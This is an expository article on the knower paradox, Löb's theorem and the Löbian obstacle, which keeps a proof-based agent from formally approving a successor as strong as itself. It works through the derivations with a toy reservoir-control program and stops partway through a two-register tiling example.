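# The knower paradox and the Löbian obstacle: can an agent verify a successor like itself?

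## What must an agent prove before it hands over to a successor?

The knower paradox and the Löbian obstacle are results in logic about reasoning that refers to itself. The knower paradox is a contradiction that follows from ordinary assumptions about knowledge once a sentence can be about whether anyone knows it. Its formal version goes back to David Kaplan and Richard Montague in 1960, as de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi recount in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (2023). The Löbian obstacle concerns successors, which are agents that another agent builds, or turns into by rewriting itself, and that then act on their own. An agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot approve a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own. The obstacle is named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

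### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir. It leaves them where they are unless it has a proof that another action is safe, which here means only that the action's expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is no lower than that of leaving the gates alone. One part of the program, the suggester, looks for promising actions and for proofs that they are safe. A much simpler part, the checker, goes through each proof line by line and allows the action only if the proof is valid, so the suggester can be brilliant without being trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, studied this design, without the reservoir, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

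Now an engineer offers the program a replacement with the same checker, the same rules of proof and a better suggester. Installing the replacement is an action like any other, so the program needs a proof that installing it is safe. Tomorrow the sensors will show some reading o, and the replacement will respond with an action π(o). Leaving aside the chance that the machine breaks down first, the expected utility of installing it is the sum, over all readings, of P(o) · U(o, π(o)), where P gives the probability of a reading and U the value of an action after that reading. Suppose the program can prove that this formula is right. Suppose it can also prove that a replacement which only ever took its own default action, d(o), would do at least as well as leaving the gates alone today. Then one thing is missing:

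for every reading o, U(o, π(o)) ≥ U(o, d(o)).

Inspecting the replacement's code gets the program most of the way. The code guarantees that after any reading the replacement either takes its default, in which case there is nothing to show, or takes an action that its checker has passed. So the program wants to reason that the replacement will have a proof, and that its action will therefore be safe. If T is the theory in which both programs write their proofs, and □T abbreviates "T proves", the step is

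□T(π(o) is safe) → π(o) is safe.

The program needs this step for every action the replacement might choose. The step is an instance of the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form "if T proves A, then A". Fallenstein and Soares show that with the schema, the program can complete the argument and approve the replacement. But if both programs use T and T is consistent, the schema is unavailable, because by Löb's theorem T cannot prove every sentence in it.

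With ten possible readings, the program might avoid the schema by working out every future action in advance. But a hundred gauges of ten levels each give 10^100 possible readings. A deeper difficulty is that the replacement's better suggester will find actions and proofs that the present program would have missed. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about them in abstract terms. This is the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should trust its successor on the basis of general facts about it, without predicting its particular actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry on an explainer site for AI alignment, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers could not foresee its moves,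 but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play to win. In formal work, the principle means that the agent may mention its successor's actions only in statements of the form "for every action" or "for some action", and the missing inequality meets this requirement.

The old program might instead keep running and check each proof as the replacement produces it. That needs no soundness schema, because the old program can repeat each proof and reach the conclusion itself. But the replacement would then only advise the old program and never act on its own.

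Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to assume that an agent in the physical world relies on proofs alone. They defend the assumption as a natural way to reason about source code, and they expect similar trouble in frameworks without proofs. The more general name for the problem is tiling. A design tiles if it approves successors of the same design, generation after generation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still introduces tiling through agents that must prove their actions good, before turning to agents that maximise expected utility.

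### Peano arithmetic, and sentences as numbers

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, specified so that a machine can decide whether a given list of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers. Its language has 0, a stroke for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical symbols. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. From these we get 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0″, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

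Seven basic axioms of this kind make up a weaker theory, Robinson arithmetic. PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. Robinson arithmetic proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 0′ = 0′ and so on for each particular number, but it does not prove that 0 + x = x for all x. PA proves this by induction, since the claim holds for 0, and if 0 + x = x then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′. Fallenstein and Soares let their agents reason in ZFC, a set theory strong enough for nearly all of mathematics, but what follows applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic.

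PA has no symbols for sentences or proofs, so Kurt Gödel gave each of them a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes a scheme in which the symbol 0 has the number 1, the stroke has 2 and the equals sign has 5. The expression "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and using these as exponents of the first three primes gives 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^1 = 2430. Factoring a number into primes reverses the process. For example, 18 is 2^1 × 3^2, which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The choice of scheme is arbitrary. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of A.

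A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code number too, and "x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y" is a relation between numbers that a machine can check and arithmetic can express. The provability predicate □T(⌜A⌝) is the arithmetical formula stating that some number x stands in this relation to ⌜A⌝. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that this formula differs from "T ⊢ A", which is our assertion, made from outside T, that a proof of A exists in T. □T(⌜A⌝) is a sentence in the language of T and can itself appear as a line in a proof. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □T(⌜A⌝), because T can verify by calculation that the proof's code number is correct. But if T does not prove A, T may be unable to prove that it doesn't.

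### Consistent theories can still be wrong

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can still prove false sentences, and an agent that acts on them can make harmful mistakes.

PA can be extended with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, □PA(⌜0 = 0′⌝), without creating a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot refute this axiom. A reservoir program that reasoned in the extended theory would never contradict itself, but it would prove that a search through all PA proofs for a contradiction eventually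 halts. If its successor were designed to open the gates when the search halts, the program would prove that the gates will open, even though the search would never halt and the gates would stay shut.

Consistency is one instance of the soundness schema. When A is 0 = 0′, the schema yields "if T proves 0 = 0′, then 0 = 0′". Since T refutes 0 = 0′, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 0′", which is how arithmetic expresses the consistency of T. An agent that could prove the whole schema for its own theory would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows is impossible unless the theory is inconsistent. Here too, each instance is easy to prove, but the general statement is not provable. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′, but even with induction it does not prove that no number does. Gödel's theorem concerns only derivability in T. The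 engineers may have excellent grounds for thinking T sound, and a stronger theory may prove it, but neither gives the agent a proof in T.

### Where fixed-point sentences come from

A fixed-point sentence is provably equivalent to a claim about itself. The diagonal lemma gives one for every property that arithmetic can express. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝). The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses substitution. Putting a number into a formula in place of x is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. Let B(x) be the formula "put the number x into the formula whose code is x, and the code of the resulting sentence has property F". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence we get by putting k into B(x). Then D is equivalent to the claim that putting k into the formula with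 code k yields a sentence whose code has property F. That formula is B(x), and putting k into it yields D, so D is equivalent to the claim that its own code has property F.

Self-reference of this kind is often harmless. In the coding scheme with 2430 and 18, every expression has an even code, because the exponent of 2 is always at least 1. PA therefore proves the fixed-point sentence when F(x) is "x is even" and refutes it when F(x) is "x is odd". According to the encyclopedia, "says of itself" should not be taken too literally, since the lemma guarantees only that D and F(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not the same meaning. Problems arise with formulas about proof or knowledge, such as "x is not provable in T", whose fixed point is Gödel's unprovable sentence.

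To express knowledge, we add a predicate K(x) to the language of PA and give the new symbol a code number. K(x) means "the agent knows the sentence with code x". The lemma then applies to formulas containing K and produces a sentence D equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝), "the agent knows that D is false". The knower paradox uses this sentence. A belief predicate B(x) would work in the same way.

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and related notions, usually treats "the agent knows that" as an operator rather than a predicate. An operator attaches directly to a sentence p, as "not" does, to form □p, whereas a predicate attaches to the name of a sentence, as "is even" attaches to the name of a number. The diagonal lemma gives self-referential sentences for a knowledge predicate K(x) because K(x) has a free variable. An operator has no such variable, so anyone who wants a sentence p equivalent to □¬p has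 to stipulate the equivalence. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) adds it as an axiom in its propositional version of the knower paradox.

This looks like a good reason to prefer operators, and Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, attributes the operator view's standing mainly to Montague's argument that predicates of necessity lead to liar-like paradox. Parent thinks the advantage is exaggerated and argues that a similar paradox arises for operators. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, defends predicates, partly because operators are expressively weak. That weakness matters for the reservoir program. "Whatever the successor proves safe is safe" is about all the successor's proofs at once, including those nobody has yet written, while an operator on its own applies to one sentence at a time. The Vingean principle thus gives the agent a reason to use predicates,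 the notation in which fixed-point sentences are unavoidable.

### Five principles about knowledge

The arguments for and against an agent's trust in itself depend on five principles. In the table, I(⌜A⌝, ⌜B⌝) means that B is derivable from A.

| Principle | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factivity (axiom T) | Whatever the agent knows is true. | K(⌜A⌝) → A | If the program knows that gate 3 is shut, gate 3 is shut. |
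| Known factivity | The agent knows each instance of factivity. | K(⌜K(⌜A⌝) → A⌝) | The program knows that if it knows gate 3 to be shut, gate 3 is shut. |
| Closure | The agent knows what follows from what it knows. | I(⌜A⌝, ⌜B⌝) ∧ K(⌜A⌝) → K(⌜B⌝) | If it knows that gates 3 and 4 are shut, it knows that gate 4 is shut. |
| KK introspection (axiom 4) | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. | K(⌜A⌝) → K(⌜K(⌜A⌝)⌝) | If it knows that gate 3 is shut, it knows that it knows this. |
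| Necessitation | The agent knows whatever the theory proves. | From ⊢ A, infer ⊢ K(⌜A⌝) | The theory proves 1 + 1 = 2, so the program knows it. |

Few philosophers dispute factivity for knowledge, though it plainly fails for belief. Known factivity is a further assumption, and *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* shows that it can be weakened without weakening factivity. If factivity is an axiom, necessitation yields known factivity, because the theory proves each instance of factivity and necessitation makes each proved instance known. Closure comes in several strengths. The version in the table concerns what is derivable from a sentence the agent knows. A common alternative, K(⌜A → B⌝) → (K(⌜A⌝) → K(⌜B⌝)), concerns conditionals the agent knows, whether or not they are logical truths, and de Vos and colleagues point out that Kaplan and Montague's premise is not an instance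 of this alternative.

The provability predicate of PA obeys necessitation, KK introspection and the conditional form of closure. Logicians call these the derivability conditions, and proofs of Löb's theorem rely on them. Provability differs from knowledge in factivity, which for □T is the soundness schema. If T is sound, every instance of the schema is true, but T does not prove them all.

The knower paradox and the Löbian obstacle both arise from an agent's general endorsement of its own conclusions. With known factivity, the agent knows, for every A, that if it knows A then A. Similarly, if the agent's theory T proved its own soundness schema, it would prove, for every A, that if T proves A then A. The agent can safely endorse a conclusion it has already reached, but a general endorsement also covers sentences it has not reached, including fixed-point sentences. Applied to these, the endorsement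 makes the principles about knowledge contradict each other, and it would make T prove every sentence. A consistent T avoids this because it does not prove the schema, so the reservoir program lacks the step it needed to approve its replacement.

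## How does the knower paradox produce a contradiction?

The paradox began as a puzzle about a school test. A class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the teacher announces a test next week on a day the students cannot know in advance. One student argues that the test cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday only Friday would be left and everyone would know. With Friday ruled out, the same reasoning rules out Wednesday, and then Monday. A surprise test therefore seems impossible, but teachers do give them.

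Kaplan and Montague took the teacher's announcement to be partly about itself. On their reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts, the teacher offers four alternatives. Three have the form "the test is on Monday and you do not know it before Monday", one for each day, and the fourth is that this announcement is known to be false. They noted that the number of days could be anything, including zero. With zero days, the announcement is just "This sentence is known to be false." If it is true, then someone knows it to be false, so it is false. It therefore cannot be true. But this argument proves that it is false, and proving something is a way of coming to know it. So someone knows that it is false, which makes it true.

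### Kaplan and Montague's derivation

The formal version shows which assumptions about knowledge this reasoning requires. D is the fixed-point sentence equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝), "the agent knows that D is false", and F is the instance of factivity for ¬D.

| Line | Sentence | Principle used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D (this is F) | Factivity |
| 3 | D → ¬D | Logic, from 1 and 2 |
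| 4 | ¬D | Logic, from 3 |
| 5 | I(⌜F⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) | Arithmetic, which can verify that lines 1 to 4 derive ¬D from F |
| 6 | K(⌜F⌝) | Known factivity |
| 7 | K(⌜¬D⌝) | Closure, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | D | Logic, from 1 and 7 |
| 9 | D ∧ ¬D | Logic, from 4 and 8 |

In lines 1 to 4, we reason about D ourselves, assuming only that whatever the agent knows is true. There is no contradiction yet, since D might be false. In lines 5 to 7, the agent reasons the same way. It knows F, and ¬D follows from F, so it knows ¬D. But D is the claim that the agent knows ¬D, so D is also true, which is a contradiction.

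De Vos and colleagues, who spell the argument out in fourteen lines, point out that it uses only one instance of each principle. This matters most for closure. Nobody knows every consequence of what they know, so a general closure principle is an idealisation, but here the agent only has to draw one short inference from one sentence. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, admits that he falls short of closure, but treats this as an accident of human limits. The derivation rules out even an ideal reasoner without those limits. It also doesn't depend on the meaning of K, so the same nine lines work if K(x) means "x is knowable in principle" or "an omniscient God knows x", and Grim concludes that the notion of omniscience is incoherent. That conclusion is only as secure as the three principles, and some philosophers would rather give up closure.

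### Montague's derivation

In 1963 Montague published a second result that needs only factivity and necessitation. This time D is equivalent to ¬K(⌜D⌝), "the agent does not know this sentence".

| Line | Sentence | Principle used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | K(⌜D⌝) → D | Factivity |
| 3 | K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝) | Logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬K(⌜D⌝) | Logic, from 3 |
| 5 | D | Logic, from 1 and 4 |
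| 6 | K(⌜D⌝) | Necessitation, from 5 |
| 7 | K(⌜D⌝) ∧ ¬K(⌜D⌝) | Logic, from 4 and 6 |

The encyclopedia attributes this version of the sentence to later commentators who carelessly moved the negation sign and got a cleaner result. But Gorbow's *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) gives it as the sentence in Montague's own proof.

The shorter derivation saves a premise at line 6, by applying necessitation to line 5. Line 5 is a theorem of a theory that has factivity among its axioms, and necessitation makes every theorem known, including those whose proofs use factivity. To get this far, Kaplan and Montague needed to assume both that the agent knows the relevant instance of factivity and that it knows what follows from that instance. In the shorter derivation, the theory proves the consequence and necessitation makes it known to the agent, so closure is no longer needed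 as a premise about knowledge. The change of sentence does not explain the saving, since *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak, 2017) starts from Montague's sentence and still derives the contradiction from factivity, known factivity and closure.

| Principle | Kaplan and Montague (1960) | Montague (1963) |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | Used, for ¬D | Used, for D |
| Known factivity | Used, for the same instance | Not a premise, though it follows by necessitation |
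| Closure | Used once | Not used |
| KK introspection | Not used | Not used |
| Necessitation | Not used | Used once |

Some commentators on the surprise test have blamed KK introspection for the student's argument, but neither derivation here uses it, so giving it up would not remove either contradiction. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* notes that some presentations of the paradox never list known factivity because necessitation supplies it.

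Once the theory has proved a sentence A, necessitation lets it also prove that the agent knows A, and Montague's derivation uses it only in this way. Necessitation does not imply that the agent knows A whenever A is true, and it cannot be applied to a sentence merely assumed for the sake of argument. Gorbow adds that it does not even give the theory the general statement "the agent knows every sentence that this theory proves". A theory that proved this statement, and also proved that the agent does not know 0 = 0′, could prove that it never proves 0 = 0′. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

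### Half of the truth schema

The liar paradox concerns a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true", or L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), where Tr is a truth predicate. The contradiction comes from the truth schema, Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, which seems to hold for any sentence A. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left-to-right half of the schema, Tr(⌜A⌝) → A, has the same form as factivity, so if we replace K with Tr and D with L, the first five lines of Montague's derivation prove L. The other half of the schema then gives Tr(⌜L⌝), which contradicts ¬Tr(⌜L⌝) from line 4.

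Knowledge lacks this other half, because A → K(⌜A⌝) for every A would mean that the agent knows every truth. A program that controls a reservoir, for example, does not know next week's rainfall. Knowledge still leads to a contradiction like the liar's, because the derivation needs the step from D to K(⌜D⌝) only for D itself. The theory has proved D by line 5, so necessitation gives K(⌜D⌝). In the 1960 version, as Jerzak observes, known factivity and closure together supply this step.

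A predicate that satisfied the truth schema would also satisfy factivity and necessitation, so Montague's theorem rules it out too. This is Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both knower results as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. They show that a predicate can be much weaker than truth and still lead to a contradiction.

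According to the encyclopedia, a sceptic who says that nobody knows anything can resolve the paradox for "This sentence is known to be false", which is then just false. The same reply fails for "No one knows this very sentence", because it makes the sentence true and the sceptic has just proved it. The sceptic would have to deny that proof brings knowledge, and sometimes it doesn't. A student may write down a valid proof after guessing that one of its steps was correct, and the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer later rejected his own proof of his fixed-point theorem. But these cases depend on human luck and doubt, which play no part when a program mechanically checks proofs and records each one that passes. Necessitation is therefore harder to deny for the program than for a person.

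### A verifier that certifies its own reliability

Suppose K(x) means "this agent has verified the sentence with code x". Factivity then means that the agent is a reliable verifier, and known factivity means that it has verified its own reliability, sentence by sentence. In Kaplan and Montague's derivation, D becomes "this agent has verified that D is false", and F becomes "if this agent has verified that D is false, then D is false". F seems a very weak claim of reliability, since it covers only one sentence.

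Suppose the reservoir program certifies F and then makes the short inference to ¬D. It has now verified that D is false. That is what D says, so D is true and the program has verified a falsehood. F is also false, because the program verified that D is false when D is true. If the program had neither certified F nor reached ¬D in some other way, D would have been false and F true. F is therefore true only if the program does not both certify it and use it to infer ¬D.

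The program can avoid the error either by not certifying F, which gives up known factivity, or by certifying F but not drawing the inference, which gives up closure. If it does neither, it is not reliable.

Montague's sentence D, "this agent never verifies this sentence", also leads to a contradiction. "Never" has to cover the program's whole run, because "has not yet verified" could be true at noon and false an hour later without contradiction. If the program's theory includes the axiom that whatever the program verifies is true, the theory proves D in five lines. A program that verifies whatever its theory proves will then verify D and so make it false. In *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, Halbach and Rossi (2024) give an informal version of the argument with the sentence "(D) is not demonstrable". By showing that this sentence cannot be demonstrated, they demonstrate it. One reply they list is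 to replace informal demonstrability with provability in a specific formal system. The agents that face the Löbian obstacle already use that notion, and for them the argument gives a limit on what the system can prove instead of a contradiction.

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. If a self-certifying verifier's theory contained both principles, there would therefore be a valid proof that opening the gates is safe and another that opening them is dangerous. The checker rejects only invalid proofs, so given the first proof, it would let the verifier open the gates instead of stalling.

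The engineers can still know that the verifier is reliable. They can watch it run, see that it never verifies Montague's sentence, and conclude that the sentence is true. The encyclopedia calls such a sentence a blindspot, meaning a consistent sentence that one particular knower cannot know, though others may. It gives an early example from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, "You do not believe this sentence". The person addressed is wrong about the sentence whether or not they believe it, but a bystander can work out whether it is true. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Gödel drew a related distinction between what mathematicians can prove and what they come to know by an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one. The difficult case for the reservoir program is a second verifier of exactly the same kind, a separate machine that reasons in the same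 theory.

### Would an operator avoid the paradox?

Montague concluded that necessity should not be a predicate of sentences. If "necessarily" is an operator, □p → p and the rule of necessitation are consistent together, as in standard modal logic, because that logic does not prove any sentence p equivalent to ¬□p. "The agent knows that" can also be treated as an operator.

The price is generality, since an operator on its own cannot express even "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too", one of Jerzak's examples. The natural repair is to add quantifiers over propositions, so that "All that Joe says is true" becomes "for every p, if Joe says that p, then p". Grim's objection is that the repair can bring the paradox back. Suppose the language can also express N(x, p), "x is the code number of the sentence p". Then we can define

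K\*(x): for some p, N(x, p) and the agent knows that p.

On the right-hand side, "the agent knows that" is purely an operator, but K\*(x) has a free variable, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. Factivity, known factivity and closure are as plausible for K\* as for K, and Kaplan and Montague's nine-line derivation of a contradiction still works. Grim calls this the Strengthened Knower.

The objection relies on N as well as on the quantifiers. A defender of operators could leave N out, and then the diagonal lemma would not apply. That is a reasonable choice for a philosopher who only wants a logic of necessity. It suits the reservoir program less well, because the program receives its successor's proofs as strings of symbols in a file and has to infer a conclusion about the gates from "this file contains a proof of the sentence with code x".

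Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, goes further and does without the quantifiers. The diagonal lemma needs codes for sentences, but the codes need not be numbers. In Grim's systems, closed formulas (formulas without free variables) encode other formulas, and an operator can attach to a closed formula. To see how this could work, let the equation "2430 = 2430" be the code of the sentence numbered 2430, and let O(2430 = 2430) hold when the agent knows that sentence. O is grammatically an operator, like "not", but O(x = x) has a free variable, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to ¬O(⌜D⌝ = ⌜D⌝).

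O is unusual because it can distinguish "2430 = 2430" from "18 = 18". Operators in standard modal logic cannot do this, since they treat provably equivalent sentences alike, and an operator for ordinary knowledge should not depend on the code either. Grim's construction therefore leaves standard modal logic as consistent as it was. It does show that the grammatical difference between operators and predicates is not enough to prevent the contradiction. The contradiction is prevented when the language gives the operator no way to apply to a sentence through its code.

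Some logicians reject Montague's conclusion. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* argues that the theorem counts against predicates only with a further assumption that nobody has to make, and that predicates can do everything operator logic requires. Defenders of either view can also adopt a hierarchy of levels, in which a knowledge predicate applies only to sentences whose own knowledge predicates are all of lower levels. The paradox needs a form of known factivity that puts K inside K, and the hierarchy rules that form out. Grim grants that a hierarchy would block the Strengthened Knower, but objects that it looks ad hoc, since the familiar notion of knowledge has no levels, and that it leaves no way to make claims about knowledge at all levels at once.

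Treating knowledge as an operator gives even less protection for a program that can read its own source code. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) presents a short proof of William Reinhardt's theorem that no machine can know both that its knowledge is factive and which program it is. Let e be the number of a program that lists the code of every sentence the machine knows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence φ, in the language of plain arithmetic, that is equivalent to "the code of φ is not on the list produced by program e". Suppose the machine knows that this list is the list of what it knows, and knows that whatever it knows is true. It can reason that if φ were on the list, φ would be known and therefore true, and so would not be on the list. Hence φ is not on the list, which is equivalent to φ. The machine has derived φ from things it knows, so by closure it knows φ, and φ is on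 the list, which is a contradiction. The self-reference comes from the program's number, and φ does not mention knowledge. The argument never applies K to a code number, so it works equally well when K is an operator.

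## How does Löb's theorem stop an agent from trusting its equal?

Montague's derivation used a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence of the opposite kind, H, which is equivalent to □T(⌜H⌝), "T proves this sentence". If T proves H, then H is true, and if T does not prove H, then H is false. Either seems possible. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H. An early version of the note covered only Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general result that we now call Löb's theorem:

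if T ⊢ □T(⌜A⌝) → A, then T ⊢ A.

The instance of the soundness schema for A is □T(⌜A⌝) → A. If T proves A, it also proves this instance, because a conditional follows from its second half. By Löb's theorem, T proves no other instances, so it can prove that its proofs of A would be reliable only if it also proves A.

### The proof

The proof resembles an ordinary-language argument called Curry's paradox. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an online textbook, gives a version with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and we have supposed that it is true, so he exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb points out that this argument, unlike the liar paradox, does not need the word "not".

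Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". In the table, □A is short for □T(⌜A⌝), and every line is a theorem of T.

| Line | Sentence | Principle used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | Logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | Distribution, from 3 |
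| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Distribution, from 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | KK introspection, for provability |
| 7 | □L → □A | Logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | The assumption of the theorem |
| 9 | □L → A | Logic, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Logic, from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | Necessitation, from 10 |
| 12 | A | Logic, from 9 and 11 |

Distribution is the conditional form of closure, □(A → B) → (□A → □B).

Let A be "opening the gates is safe". Lines 2 to 7 show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of A. If T proves L, it also proves □L → A, by line 2, and □L, by necessitation, so it proves A. By line 8, if T proves that opening the gates is safe, then opening the gates is safe. So if T proves L, opening the gates is safe. This statement is L itself, so T has proved L, and A follows without any information about the water level.

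Löb took two of the three conditions, distribution and necessitation, from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. He added the third, KK introspection, in the form □A → □□A. The third condition is the hardest to prove for PA, and the details fill about a dozen pages, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

Montague didn't need KK introspection because he assumed factivity for every sentence, including the fixed point. With the corresponding assumption here, □L → L, line 9 would follow directly from lines 1 and 2. Löb assumes soundness only for A, which might be an ordinary sentence about gates, and needs the extra conditions to get from L to A. The theorem therefore still applies to an agent that vouches only for its proofs of ordinary sentences and leaves out the self-referential ones.

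Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is the contradiction 0 = 0′. If T proves its own consistency, it proves □(0 = 0′) → 0 = 0′, which is the instance of the soundness schema for A. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 0′, so T is inconsistent. Here L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then 0 = 0′", which is equivalent to "L is not provable", so L is Gödel's sentence.

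An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If a candidate successor came with a proof in its own theory that the theory is consistent, that would be a reason to reject the successor.

### Believing in one's own accuracy

An agent that merely believes its beliefs are accurate, without requiring proof or knowledge, can still end up with inconsistent beliefs. The derivations of the knower paradox do not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false and so factivity fails, but Richmond Thomason proved a related result for belief in 1980. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) recounts that Thomason considered an ideal believer, who believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The other conditions include KK introspection for belief and that the believer believes, for each sentence A, that if they believe A then A is true.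 If such a believer also accepts Robinson arithmetic, which is enough for the diagonal lemma, they believe every sentence.

*Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) draws a parallel between reasoners who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* turns Löb's proof into a story. A trusted doctor tells a patient with rheumatism that a cure on a distant island is largely psychological and will work if the patient believes it will. The patient accepts this but sees no reason to expect that belief ever to come. Everyone on the island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells the patient that the cure will work if the patient ever believes the native is a knight.

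The patient now reasons as follows. Suppose I believe that this native is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the cure will work, and my doctor says that if I believe it will work, it will. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work. That is what the native said, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

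The doctor's advice has the form "if you believe A, then A", and the native's statement serves as L. An agent that reasons in arithmetic doesn't need the native's statement, because the diagonal lemma provides a suitable L for every A. If such an agent believes "if I believe A, then A" for some A, it ends up believing A. This helps the patient if the doctor was right. But a reasoner who believes "if I believe A, then A" for every A, whom Smullyan calls conceited, ends up believing every sentence if they meet Löb's conditions.

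Believing only in one's own consistency does not help, because Gödel's theorem applies to belief as well as proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows this for KD45, a standard logic of belief with an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. By the rule of necessitation, the agent believes every theorem of the logic, including this axiom. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent believes a contradiction. The usual defence is that KD45 has no such sentences, but Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about them and that advanced artificial agents will too.

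An agent may thus be perfectly accurate and still be unable to believe that it is. This would do little harm if the agent only had to run its own checker, but it becomes a problem when the agent has to decide whether to build another agent that works the same way.

### A parent, a successor and two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to this decision. They chose proofs because a self-modifying agent may go through many generations. If each new generation had an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic mistake, a line of a hundred would have about a 63% chance of at least one. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. They also thought early self-modification would happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to be useful. However, they described their model as very far from a realistic AI.

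In the model, a parent A1 can build a successor A0, and both follow the same rule: act only if you have proved that the action achieves the goal G. An agent with no such proof does nothing. Let b be the statement that A0 takes a certain action. By reading A0's code, A1 can prove that

for every action b, b → □T(⌜b → G⌝).

In words, A0 takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. To approve A0, A1 has to prove that

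for every action b, b → G.

To get from the first statement to the second, A1 needs □T(⌜b → G⌝) → (b → G) for every b. As with the reservoir program, the missing step is the soundness schema.

Their example shows that the argument fails even for a simple task. The goal is to write two numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12 into two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. Achieving the goal is worth 20, doing nothing is worth 0, and writing any other pair is worth −1000. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected value of 20p − 1000(1 − p), so it is better than doing nothing only if p is above 1000/1020, or about 98%.

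A1 could prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, then write 2 and 6 itself. Suppose A1 instead tries to leave the job to A0, without working out in advance which numbers A0 will choose. A0's code lets it write two numbers only if it has a proof in T that their sum is 8 and their product is 12.

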